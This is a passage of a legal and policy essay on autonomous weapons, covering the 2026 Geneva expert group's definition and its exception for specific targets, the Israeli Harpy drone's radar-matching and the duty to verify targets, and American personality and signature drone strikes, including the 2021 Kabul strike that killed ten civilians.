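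The March wording was stricter. It excluded a system from the definition when the personnel "chooses the specific target(s)" for it to attack. The bracketed plural permits several targets, but each has to be specific, which a whole class is not. "Chooses" also suggests picking from candidates, while someone can "determine" targets just by setting a rule. Read strictly, however, the March wording required somebody to choose every tank in a formation. The June version allows someone to select the formation as a whole, but as a result it may also allow them to select a whole class of targets.

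When the group met for its last session on 31 August, subparagraph 1A had become paragraph 25A of a draft report. The chair suggested the wording "specific group of targets", but the ICRC and several delegations preferred "group of specific targets". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Bangladesh argued that the chair's version could let a weapon pick out individuals within a broader category, while the alternative would make clear that a human had determined each one. Spain and South Korea thought a second "specific" added little.

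In the convoy example, the order of the words would affect whether the operator had selected the vet's car. Selecting "that convoy" as a specific group might count as selecting every vehicle in it, including one that joined later. If the operator had to determine each vehicle, the vet's car would not count as selected.

Norway explained its own understanding of the exception the next day, according to another United Nations transcript. The exception would apply to one vehicle with a known licence plate, or to one convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road, even if nobody had singled out the individual tanks. It would not apply to enemy combatants in general. It also would not apply to three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield, because they were neither a single target nor a group in one place.

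The last example oddly implies that a weapon sent after three people whom a commander chose by name is autonomous, while one sent against a column of forty tanks that nobody had examined separately is not. Under the American directive, which uses the plural "individual targets", a weapon intended to engage only those three people would be semi-autonomous. One argument for Norway's view, which Norway didn't make, is that a weapon with three separate targets has to find each of them and may have to decide which to attack first.

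States also disagreed about timing. Ireland called the second sentence a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack as well as to the target. The chair then tried adding "and the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the important question is who determines the target, not when the attack happens. China pointed out that since the First World War some weapons have gone off when something triggers them, so operators can't know the moment in advance. Singapore added that people can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but can't determine them.

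These objections are fair criticisms of the wording, but they don't refute Ireland's point. A brigade may determine a specific formation of tanks that then scatters before the brigade's drones arrive. An exception that depends only on what somebody determined before launch doesn't account for that change.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, the chair put several understandings about the paragraph on record. The United Nations transcript shows that the wording was then "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this meant a group that the personnel themselves had determined, such as a particular formation. A category or class within which the system itself determines what to identify, select and engage remains covered by the first sentence.

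On the chair's account, "group" does not cover a whole class. His statement helps to interpret the paragraph but is not part of it, and it leaves some of the earlier questions open. The three combatants in Norway's example could be a grouping that personnel determined, although Norway had classified them the other way. The chair also did not mention any condition about the timing or circumstances of an attack.

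He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those and had not adopted them. This is an important difference from the American directive, which classifies a weapon partly by its intended use. But the capability test fits awkwardly with paragraph 25A. A drone able to hunt for any radar keeps that ability even when its operator sends it to bomb one known depot, so the test would include it, while the exception in paragraph 25A would exclude it for that attack. The chair asked delegations to read the provisions together, which presumably means that such a drone meets the definition on some missions and not on others.

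The group then stopped the clock to keep negotiating, and adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report kept a definition, a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development and a reference to ethical considerations.

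Of the requirements dropped from earlier drafts, the most relevant to target selection was that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC had urged governments to keep it. The adopted report doesn't mention predictability or reliability, or whether anyone can explain or trace what the weapon did. The chair, presenting the report a few days later, described a looser requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

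### Limits on what a weapon may seek

Another approach is to restrict the targets that a weapon may look for, whoever is said to select them. In 2019, Article 36 proposed building rules around target profiles. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) contained two rules of this kind.

The first rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that otherwise use a target profile representing people. Soldiers can be lawful targets, but the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces or criminals would acquire the weapons. The rule would not prevent a weapon from killing people inside a target such as a tank, because the target profile represents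 the vehicle and not its crew.

The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and they can lose that status between a weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and then returns to carrying ordinary passengers. The drafts of May and December 2025 included this restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

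Together these rules would limit the designations a commander could give a weapon. "Any armoured carrier of this model" would generally be acceptable, because the vehicle's type makes it a military objective. "Any vehicle following an armoured carrier" would not be, because a civilian car could fit that description. A description of suspicious behaviour by people on foot would fall under the first rule.

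Because such rules don't depend on the meaning of "select", inspectors could ask what a weapon's profiles represent without first settling whether the operator or the machine chose the target. But a permitted profile can still match the wrong thing, so the weapon's accuracy would still depend on its sensors and stored data. In November, after the group had finished its work, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

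### The objections to binding rules and the new mandate

Governments that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons do not generally argue that the weapons should operate outside the law. According to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia held that existing international humanitarian law already applies in full. It saw no convincing argument for more restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form.

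Turkey joined the consensus in September but said the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. In its view, references to human control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also stressed that the definition is descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings, as another subparagraph provides. Governments can therefore reopen the wording of paragraph 25, including the exception for specific targets.

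If each state decides for itself what human control requires, two states could accept the same definition and apply it differently. One might require an operator to examine every target, while another might require only that a commander approved a formation the day before. Russia would presumably answer that the law already holds both to the same duty to verify their targets. That is true of states bound by the same rules, but the duty does not specify how much of the selecting a person must do.

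The convention's parties met for their review conference in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to Ziegler's Swissinfo report, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), but the United States and others opposed a mandate for them. The conference reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. A group of governmental experts now has two years to elaborate an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol is one possibility.

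## The Harpy drone, which attacks a type of target within an area

A weapon is autonomous under both the American directive and the Geneva definition if people choose only the type of target and the weapon finds the individual targets. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars, has worked this way for decades.

### How the Harpy finds a radar

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition that dives into its target and explodes. It is meant to destroy the radars that anti-aircraft defences depend on. During the 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel successfully used a mixture of radar-homing missiles and decoy drones against such defences. It developed the Harpy from that experience, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

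Before launch, people give the Harpy a search area and a library of radar signatures, and decide how closely a signal must match one of them. Radar models differ in the frequency and timing of their radio pulses, so a receiver can often identify a model from its pulses alone. The Harpy flies to the area, switches on its seeker and compares the signals it picks up with the library. If a signal matches closely enough, the Harpy dives at the source without further human approval. Sari notes that the drone automatically abandons the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

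If several radars match, the weapon may follow pre-programmed rules on which to attack first. If it can't find its preferred kind of target, it is supposed to move on to secondary ones. SIPRI reports that a later version, the Harpy NG, can store several such sets of instructions and circle for nine hours.

IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the drone "fully autonomous". The brochure lists searching, identifying, acquiring, attacking and destroying among the drone's functions, but not selecting. On its website, IAI advertises that forces can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is.

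In its survey, SIPRI identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. Germany, Britain and the United States had begun similar projects and cancelled them, partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

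The three newer Israeli weapons also have a mode in which a human operator supervises the attack and can abort it. A 2014 article in Just Security described the Harop as having a person in the loop for both selection and engagement. This is compatible with SIPRI's account for most missions, since SIPRI found that the fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences.

### What the crew has selected

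Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at ten in the morning to search an area 20 kilometres square for two hours. Its target library holds two models of enemy radar, one that guides missiles and one that detects aircraft, and the crew gives the first priority. Intelligence officers know of three missile-guiding radars in the area. At half past eleven, a fourth that nobody knew about starts transmitting beside a hospital, and the Harpy dives at it.

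The crew chose the place, the hours, the two radar models, their ranking and how close a match had to be, but nobody chose the fourth radar. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, people had determined that any radar of these models was to be attacked, but not that this particular one was. Under the 2023 definition, the Harpy itself identified this radar for engagement.

The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) wrote in *Out of the Loop* that semi-autonomous weapons engage "specific targets or categories of targets" that a human operator selects. By that wording, the Harpy is instead semi-autonomous, because its crew selected a category. The wording was easier to defend before the Pentagon excluded types of target in 2023. But it sets no limit on how broad a category can be, so an operator who told a drone to attack "enemy vehicles" would count as having selected every one of them.

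Sari rejects the comparison of the Harpy to a mine, which would suggest that the Harpy selects nothing and merely reacts to a signal, as a mine reacts to a footstep. In his view, a mine typically applies no criteria and makes no choice, whereas the Harpy searches for targets and compares them with its library. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they too apply force in response to a sensor without human intervention. Sari's distinction is a matter of degree, since a mine that only a vehicle's weight can set off also applies a criterion. But a Harpy with a ranked list can pass over one suitable target to look for a better one, which a mine cannot do.

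The Harpy resembles the HARM, an American radar-homing missile, but a pilot normally fires the HARM at a radar whose location is already known. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* attributes the difference to the loitering munition's longer flight time, which lets it search for missile sites that nobody has located. What the crew knows at launch has less influence on what the munition hits the longer it flies.

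### Coordinates and kill boxes

The operator of a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates designates the target only by its location. Sari holds that such a weapon cannot select targets, because people have already chosen the target and the weapon only delivers the explosion. That is a fair description of an attack on a bridge. If the target is a vehicle, however, the operator has selected a place, and has selected the vehicle only for as long as it stays there.

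If one of the three known radars drove away, a missile sent to its old position would miss, but the Harpy could find the radar once it transmitted. The Harpy would equally attack another radar of the same model.

In American doctrine, a kill box is a block of airspace and the ground beneath it where aircrews may attack without coordinating each strike with the commander who set it up. They must still identify each target and follow the rules of engagement. The commander selects only the area, leaving the crews to select targets within it. The Harpy's search area resembles a kill box, except that the drone replaces the aircrew and identifies targets by matching them to a library of signatures.

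Designating an area for attack does not make everything inside it a lawful target. In 2009, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. As Sari recounts, they rejected the argument that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place, and required civilian and military objects to be distinguished case by case.

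However, the Harpy's crew can use the box to infer which side a radar belongs to, which they cannot tell from its signature. Two neighbouring countries may have bought the same radar, and their signals could look alike. If the crew draws the box well inside enemy territory, a matching radar there probably belongs to the enemy. In that case, the crew designates a type of target within a location, using the location as a proxy for allegiance.

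### Nature, location, purpose and use

Whether the Harpy may lawfully attack what it finds depends first on article 52(2) of the First Additional Protocol, which defines a military objective by two tests. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose (its intended future use) or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

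Each of the four grounds suits some designations better than others. All the examples below except the school come from the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

| Ground | Example | Closest designation | What a stored signature can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A military radar | Type | What kind of object it is |
| Location | A hill | Location | Nothing about why the place matters |
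| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | Behaviour, as a clue to intentions | The bridge, but not the enemy's plans |
| Use | A school from which soldiers are firing | Behaviour | The building, but not what people are doing in it |

Designation by type works best for objects that are military by nature. A military radar contributes to military action wherever it stands, so people can judge in advance that any radar of that model does so. The ICRC adds that such objects are usually easier to tell from civilian ones. A weapon that looks for a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting.

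Even a military radar has to pass the second test. Destroying one that has stood in a scrapyard for years would probably offer no advantage. The Harpy would ignore such a radar because it responds only to radars that are transmitting. Its target designation therefore includes a behaviour as well as a type. The signal still doesn't reveal whether the radar is a decoy.

A school becomes a military objective if soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when that use ends, unless it qualifies on another ground. In cases of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a school is not in military use. A stored image of the building would look the same before, during and after the fighting. A sensor might detect gunfire, but it would also have to establish that the shots came from the school and not the street outside, and that the firing had not stopped before the weapon arrived.

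In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including air defences, artillery and a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI notes that the operators reportedly used the mode that keeps a human in the loop. A weapon's target library could include both air-defence radars and buses, but only the passengers and what the bus was doing could make it a military target.

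IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller version whose seeker combines a camera and infrared sensor with a radar receiver, so that it can also attack things that don't transmit. An enemy crew can escape the original Harpy by switching off its radar, though it then can't use it to watch for aircraft. Switching off may not be enough to escape the Mini Harpy. But the weapon then has to identify targets by appearance, and the brochure advertises automatic search for and attack on "targets of all types". That could include objects whose appearance gives little indication of whether they are military.

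### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to check that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid the attack. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who did everything feasible and was still wrong has not breached this duty.

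Sari's 2026 paper asks how anyone can fulfil this duty when the weapon picks the target. He starts by dividing verification into four elements:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the object is a military objective in law
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the first three steps relate

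Sari calls the last element "individuation". In NATO's procedure it corresponds to positive identification.

He then argues that the duty applies to the particular object struck. He relies partly on the article's wording, "the objectives to be attacked", and on earlier drafts going back to 1958. Case law also supports him. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges did not consider it enough to assert that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

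Sari then argues that the duty continues until the attack. A headquarters that was a military objective on Monday may be an empty building by Thursday. British military guidance therefore requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's presence on an approved list isn't enough to justify an attack.

When a crew launches a Harpy at an unknown radar, the crew can decide that radars of this model are lawful targets and can check that the library is accurate. It cannot confirm that the object about to be struck is one of them, because the Harpy hasn't found it yet. He therefore concludes that the crew cannot completely fulfill the duty to verify at activation and leaves some of the verification to the machine.

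This makes the threshold for a match important in law. States disagree about how much doubt an attacker may have. Sari reports that Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. He thinks the standard should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A human can apply a stricter standard near a hospital than in a desert, but a Harpy with a fixed threshold applies the same standard everywhere.

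### How two weapons divide the checks

Sari tests his argument on two simplified cases, the first modelled on the Harpy. In it, people complete the legal assessment before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then gathers signals, assesses how well they match that class of target and confirms that a particular source belongs to it.

He regards the machine's share of the work as modest, for two reasons. The Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the class, a hostile radar's signal. It also strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match, so it doesn't have to track the target for long. The second reason is sound, particularly as the Harpy breaks off if the signal stops. The first wrongly assumes that the signal shows hostility. The signal shows only the model of radar, and people have to infer from the radar's location whether it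 is hostile.

The second case is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. Sari imagines a force sending these weapons to search an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The weapons classify what they see, rank the matches, divide the attack among themselves and track the chosen vehicles until impact. In the munition's usual use, according to Rafael, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns a target to each weapon.

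People still define the two classes and judge them to be lawful targets, but the weapon now does more of the verification. It recognises vehicles by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally important ones. A crane lorry with its boom lowered might have much the same outline as a self-propelled gun. The weapon must also verify throughout its approach that it is still following the vehicle it selected. If it could adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would start to change the class that people had approved. A Mini Harpy looking for silent targets would be closer to this weapon than to the original Harpy.

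Article 57(3) also applies to the ranking. It requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage to choose the one whose attack is expected to cause the least danger to civilians. Sari argues that nobody can fully apply this rule before the weapon has found the possible targets. A list that ranks radars by model would send the Harpy to the missile-guiding radar beside the hospital before a less important radar in open country, which would be the wrong order if the two offered a similar advantage.

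The rule against disproportionate harm raises the same problem, since the expected civilian harm depends on where the target is. Sari sees three ways to comply: the weapon can send information to a human who judges whether the attack is proportionate, make that judgment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The original Harpy's radar seeker cannot recognise a hospital, so the drone cannot judge proportionality or detect the risk itself unless people have marked the hospital in advance as a place to avoid. Sending the information to a human would put an operator back in charge of the attack.

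### Whether people can finish the checks before launch

The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention after activation, the ICRC reasons that people must complete this legal assessment before activating it. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and compares this to the rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

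The crew must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make anywhere in the area while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on the targets, area, duration and presence of civilians. It would regard an attack as indiscriminate if the crew activated a weapon against a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon.

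Sari replies that the technical and legal parts of verification cannot be separated cleanly. When a Harpy matches a signal to its library, it does some of the information-gathering and checking that article 57 requires. He also argues that if only people may make the legal determinations, and only before activation, then nobody can lawfully use a weapon that finds its own targets, because the last element of verification always comes later. The ICRC does not argue that all such weapons are unlawful, so Sari concludes that it should drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

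The ICRC's position is stronger than this suggests, because a person can sometimes verify every member of a group without knowing which one a weapon will strike. If officers have examined the three known radars and can be confident that no other radar will transmit in the box before noon, their general judgment about the box covers whichever of the three the Harpy attacks.

The fourth radar is different because the officers had verified nothing about it, although they could have correctly predicted that any other radar of that model would be the enemy's. Sari's argument is strongest here, and IAI advertises the Harpy for this situation, in which nobody knows the target's location.

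However, article 57 requires only what is feasible. Once a crew has launched a weapon that it cannot recall, it can do nothing more to verify the target, so whether it complied has to depend on what it did before launch, including its choice of that weapon. This supports the ICRC's emphasis on activation, even though Sari is right that the weapon still has to perform a check.

The two positions are also closer than the dilemma implies. The ICRC thinks a crew still has responsibilities after launch. It wants attackers to keep collecting information during the attack where feasible, and wants autonomous weapons to allow a human to intervene and deactivate them. Sari limits what crews may delegate. He argues that people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.

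They would still disagree about some launches. The ICRC would expect the crew to rule out an unlawful strike beside the hospital before launching the Harpy. Since a mobile radar can park almost anywhere, the crew would probably have to exclude the hospital's surroundings from the search area or not launch. Sari could accept a more capable weapon searching the whole area if it could either recognise the hospital and break off its attack or pass the decision to an operator.

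The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a crew from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If the crew also had a Harop and a reliable radio link, it might have to use the Harop in its supervised mode. The operator could look at the fourth radar, see the hospital and call off the attack as late as a few seconds before impact.

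## American drone strikes on named people and on patterns of behaviour

When an American drone crew attacks suspected militants, people choose every target. Crews have still killed people nobody meant to attack, because a phone signal or the description of a car can lead them to the wrong person.

In a "personality strike", officials know whom they mean to kill and have usually approved that person by name. In a "signature strike", they attack people whose identities they don't know, because those people fit a pattern, or signature, that officials associate with militants. An American court opinion in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* lists where people live, whom they associate with and how they behave as possible elements of a signature.

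American officials long spoke in public only of strikes on specific individuals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Signature strikes, which target patterns of behaviour, were probably more common. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cited a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, only 8 per cent of whom were senior enough for officials to have known their identities beforehand. The share of strikes aimed at named people may have been higher than 8 per cent, because an attack on one named commander can also kill several of his guards.

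### How officials approved a name

Leaked Pentagon slides describe how, until at least May 2013, Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the armed forces' most secretive units, obtained approval for strikes in Yemen and Somalia. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, a task force and intelligence agencies built a case against a suspect and summarised it on a "baseball card". The case went to the regional military command, then to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary. Senior members of the National Security Council and their deputies examined it before the president decided.

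According to Lawfare's summary of the slides, approval took 79 days on average and 27 at the shortest. By then, analysts had gathered intelligence on the targets for an average of six years. Officials refused four of the 24 proposals in the study.

The president's approval gave the military 60 days to attempt the killing, Mother Jones (2015) reported. The president approved killing the person without knowing when or where the attack would happen, and so without knowing who else might be nearby. In the terms of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the president made the "determination" that someone was to be attacked, and others later made the "identification".

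A person's behaviour may also be the reason their name is on the kill list. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a journalist claimed that an American program called SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, and said he believed this had put him on the kill list.

### Following a telephone

American intelligence agencies hunt people mainly through their mobile phones, according to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*. A drone can carry a simulated phone mast, code-named GILGAMESH, that makes a suspect's phone respond to it. A former drone operator, quoted in the Intercept and again in emptywheel's *Death by Geolocation* (2014), said, "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones". A house can serve the same purpose as a phone if officials believe the suspect sleeps there.

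This method works only if the phone belongs to the named person and he is carrying it. If he has lent out his SIM card, a crew tracking the phone can kill the borrower instead. *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (The Brooks Review, 2014) quotes a warning from the Intercept about this risk.

Officials can also be wrong about whose phone it is, as happened in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan. American special forces said they had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) documented that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Clark interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit responsible, and found Amin alive in Pakistan. The military still maintained that the two names belonged to one man.

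The Takhar airstrike may not have involved a drone, but the attackers found their target in the same way. A senior officer quoted in Foust's *Pretty Unreal* (2011) said that "we were not tracking the names" but targeting the telephones. The attackers seem to have struck the man they were following but been mistaken about who he was. Positive identification just before the strike would not have saved him if it had confirmed only that the phone was where they expected. Someone who knew either him or the man they mistook him for could have corrected the error, but Clark found that the attackers had almost no human intelligence.

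### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, an attack on Kabul airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and more than 100 Afghans. The military then received intelligence that the group was planning another attack using a white Toyota Corolla, a popular model in Afghanistan according to TIME.

On 29 August, Zemari Ahmadi stopped his white Corolla at a building that the military believed ISIS-K was using. The crew of a Reaper drone tracked the car and fired a Hellfire missile at 4:53 p.m., as Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his home. It killed Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children, according to the list of the dead published by the campaign group CIVIC (2021). Seven of the ten were under 18.

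The operators had seen a common model of car stop at a building that the military believed was linked to ISIS-K. From this and other intelligence, they inferred that the car carried ISIS-K fighters and explosives. The military was looking for one particular car, so this was not a typical signature strike. But it had to recognise that car by its description and behaviour, and both also fitted Ahmadi's.

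The Pentagon defended the strike for weeks. On 17 September it called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said that no Islamic State members had died (Michigan Public, 2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the intelligence and communications that the strike team had used. He found execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes), but no violation of the law of war (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). He also found evidence, which the team had missed, that a child was at the site two minutes before the launch.

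Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had hours. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Nobody faced disciplinary action. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the team did everything feasible to verify its target, because the Pentagon published a fact sheet and kept the full report classified.

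### Two legal routes to attacking a person

Under the law of war, the two main grounds for attacking someone who belongs to no state's army are membership of an organised armed group, which is a form of allegiance, and direct participation in hostilities, which is behaviour. The legal test for objects, based on their nature, location, purpose or use, applies to a group's buildings and weapons but not to the people near them.

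The ICRC's 2009 guidance accepts membership as a ground only for people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. An enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep. Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection only while directly participating.

To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, must cause that harm directly, and must be intended to support one side against another. The ICRC generally takes "directly" to mean in one causal step, but it also includes acts that are an integral part of a coordinated operation.

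The United States defines both membership and participation more broadly than the ICRC does. Brookman-Byrne's doctoral thesis, *International law and lethal drone strikes* (2018), compares the ICRC's tests with those in the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. Under the manual, formal members of a group can be targeted even if they have no combat function, and travelling with the group's members or attending its training camp is evidence of membership. The manual also counts as participation any act that "effectively and substantially" contributes to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations.

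Suppose an armed group has a gunman, a cook who has formally joined, and a farmer who lays a roadside bomb for it about once a month. The ICRC's test and the American one both allow an attack on the gunman at any time. The cook is a civilian under the ICRC's test but a target under the American one. The ICRC would allow an attack on the farmer only while he is preparing a bomb, laying it, or travelling to or from the place where he lays it. On the wider view of repeated participation, he can also be attacked in the weeks between bombs.

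Critics call the ICRC's position on the farmer a "revolving door" of protection. Its position on the cook can also be criticised, since an army's cook is a combatant whom the enemy may attack at any time. The ICRC's position is stronger when the attackers don't know who anyone is. Armed groups rarely publish lists of their members, and a drone's camera can show that a man is in a camp but not what his job is. The American test gives his presence there more weight as evidence, which makes mistakes about civilians more likely.

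Brookman-Byrne examined three strikes on named leaders and concluded that all three men met the ICRC's narrower test. In such strikes, the disagreement over participation matters mainly for the people nearby. A drone strike in March 2016 killed Hassan Ali Dhoore, a leader of the Somali group al-Shabaab, and two other people. If those two helped the group only occasionally, whether they counted as civilians would depend on which view the attackers took.

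Allegiance also raises the question of which groups are part of the conflict. In Just Security's *Belonging to a Party to a Non-International Armed Conflict*, Ryan Goodman defended a legal basis, which Heller had criticised, for attacking "associated forces" of al-Qaeda. Whether past conduct can justify an attack is also disputed. Just Security describes media reports that Israeli military lawyers rejected some attacks on people who had taken part in the massacre of 7 October 2023. The lawyers reportedly reasoned that past participation alone was not enough because the law permits force to prevent attacks, not to punish them.

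### Which signatures are lawful

In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), Heller first asks of each signature whether the conduct, if it really happened, would make a person a lawful target. He then asks whether the attackers had enough evidence that it did happen. He took the signatures from press reports and leaks because the government kept its own list secret. The table compares his conclusions with Brookman-Byrne's.

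| Signature | Heller | Brookman-Byrne |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Lawful | Agrees, on either the ICRC's or the American test |
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | The lorry is a target, but its driver may not be unless the delivery is part of an operation |
| Handling explosives | Lawful | The explosives are a target, but someone who only makes or stores them may not be |
| Al-Qaeda compounds and training camps | Lawful | The site is a target, but being there does not prove participation |
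| Armed men travelling towards fighting | Possibly lawful | Needs a further link to hostilities |
| Running a training camp | Possibly lawful, near the camp | Lawful at any time on the American view |
| Training to join al-Qaeda | Possibly lawful | Lawful on both tests |
| Facilitating attacks | Depends on the kind of help | Agrees that remote support, such as money, is not enough |
| Being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity | Unlawful | Agrees, but doubts that there is proof of its use |
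| Consorting with militants | Unlawful | Agrees if the ground is participation, but less clear if it is membership |
| Armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Unlawful | Agrees, but finds little evidence of its use |
| "Suspicious" compounds in militant areas | Unlawful | Agrees, but finds little evidence of its use |

Some of these signatures describe conduct that is itself a ground for attack. A crew that correctly sees a man carrying ammunition to fighters in the middle of a battle doesn't need to know anything else about him. Other signatures are only clues, such as a rifle, which may suggest that a man belongs to an armed group. But Heller noted in a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013) that nearly all men in Yemen are armed.

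Even a fairly accurate signature can match mostly civilians when few of the people under observation are militants. In a hypothetical district with 20,000 men, 200 of them militants, a signature that fits 80 per cent of the militants and 2 per cent of the other men would match 160 militants and 396 civilians. A crew that attacked on that signature alone would be wrong about seven times out of ten.

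More surveillance could separate the two groups. Officials have said that signature strikes relied on days of drone footage and other sources. Heller doubted that this was usually enough, because the intercepts and informants needed to confirm membership were scarce in the targeted regions, and agencies were unlikely to use them on low-ranking fighters.

The signatures that officials described also varied greatly in precision. The examples from Pakistan in ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* ranged from unknown people assembling a car bomb to "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", which a former ambassador said was the definition. The reported rules for Yemen were stricter and often required signs of a plot against Americans.

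A signature resembles the Harpy's library of radar signals, except that people do the matching. Whoever writes the signature chooses a class of people, and the crew or its commander then chooses individuals from it. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous under American policy, because an operator selects each target. A reader named Robert Clarke, commenting on Heller's summary, asked whether the people who set up the programme could be criminally responsible. He cited the *High Command* trial after the Second World War, where the evidence against one German general included his criteria for deciding when troops should kill captured commandos.

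Heller relied on treaty rules, and another commenter, Lesley Wexler, wanted him to state which of them the United States accepted as binding. The answer matters for the contested signatures, since Brookman-Byrne found several that would be lawful only on a broad American reading of the law. Both authors distinguish these questions from a state's right of self-defence. Even if that right justifies using force in another country, the attackers must still show that the particular person was a lawful target. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies instead, and Heller concluded that most of the signature strikes permitted in war would violate it.

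### Counting civilian deaths

Brookman-Byrne gives three estimates of civilian deaths from American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia between January 2009 and December 2015. The estimates cover both personality and signature strikes. The government's figures cover strikes "outside areas of active hostilities", including some that did not involve drones.

| Source | Strikes | Civilians killed | Method |
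|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 | 64–116 | Official assessments, with intelligence that outsiders cannot see |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 499–523 | 321–741 | News and local sources that credibly reported the dead as civilians |
| New America Foundation | 508 | 216–254 | At least two credible media sources, with disputed cases counted as "unknown" |

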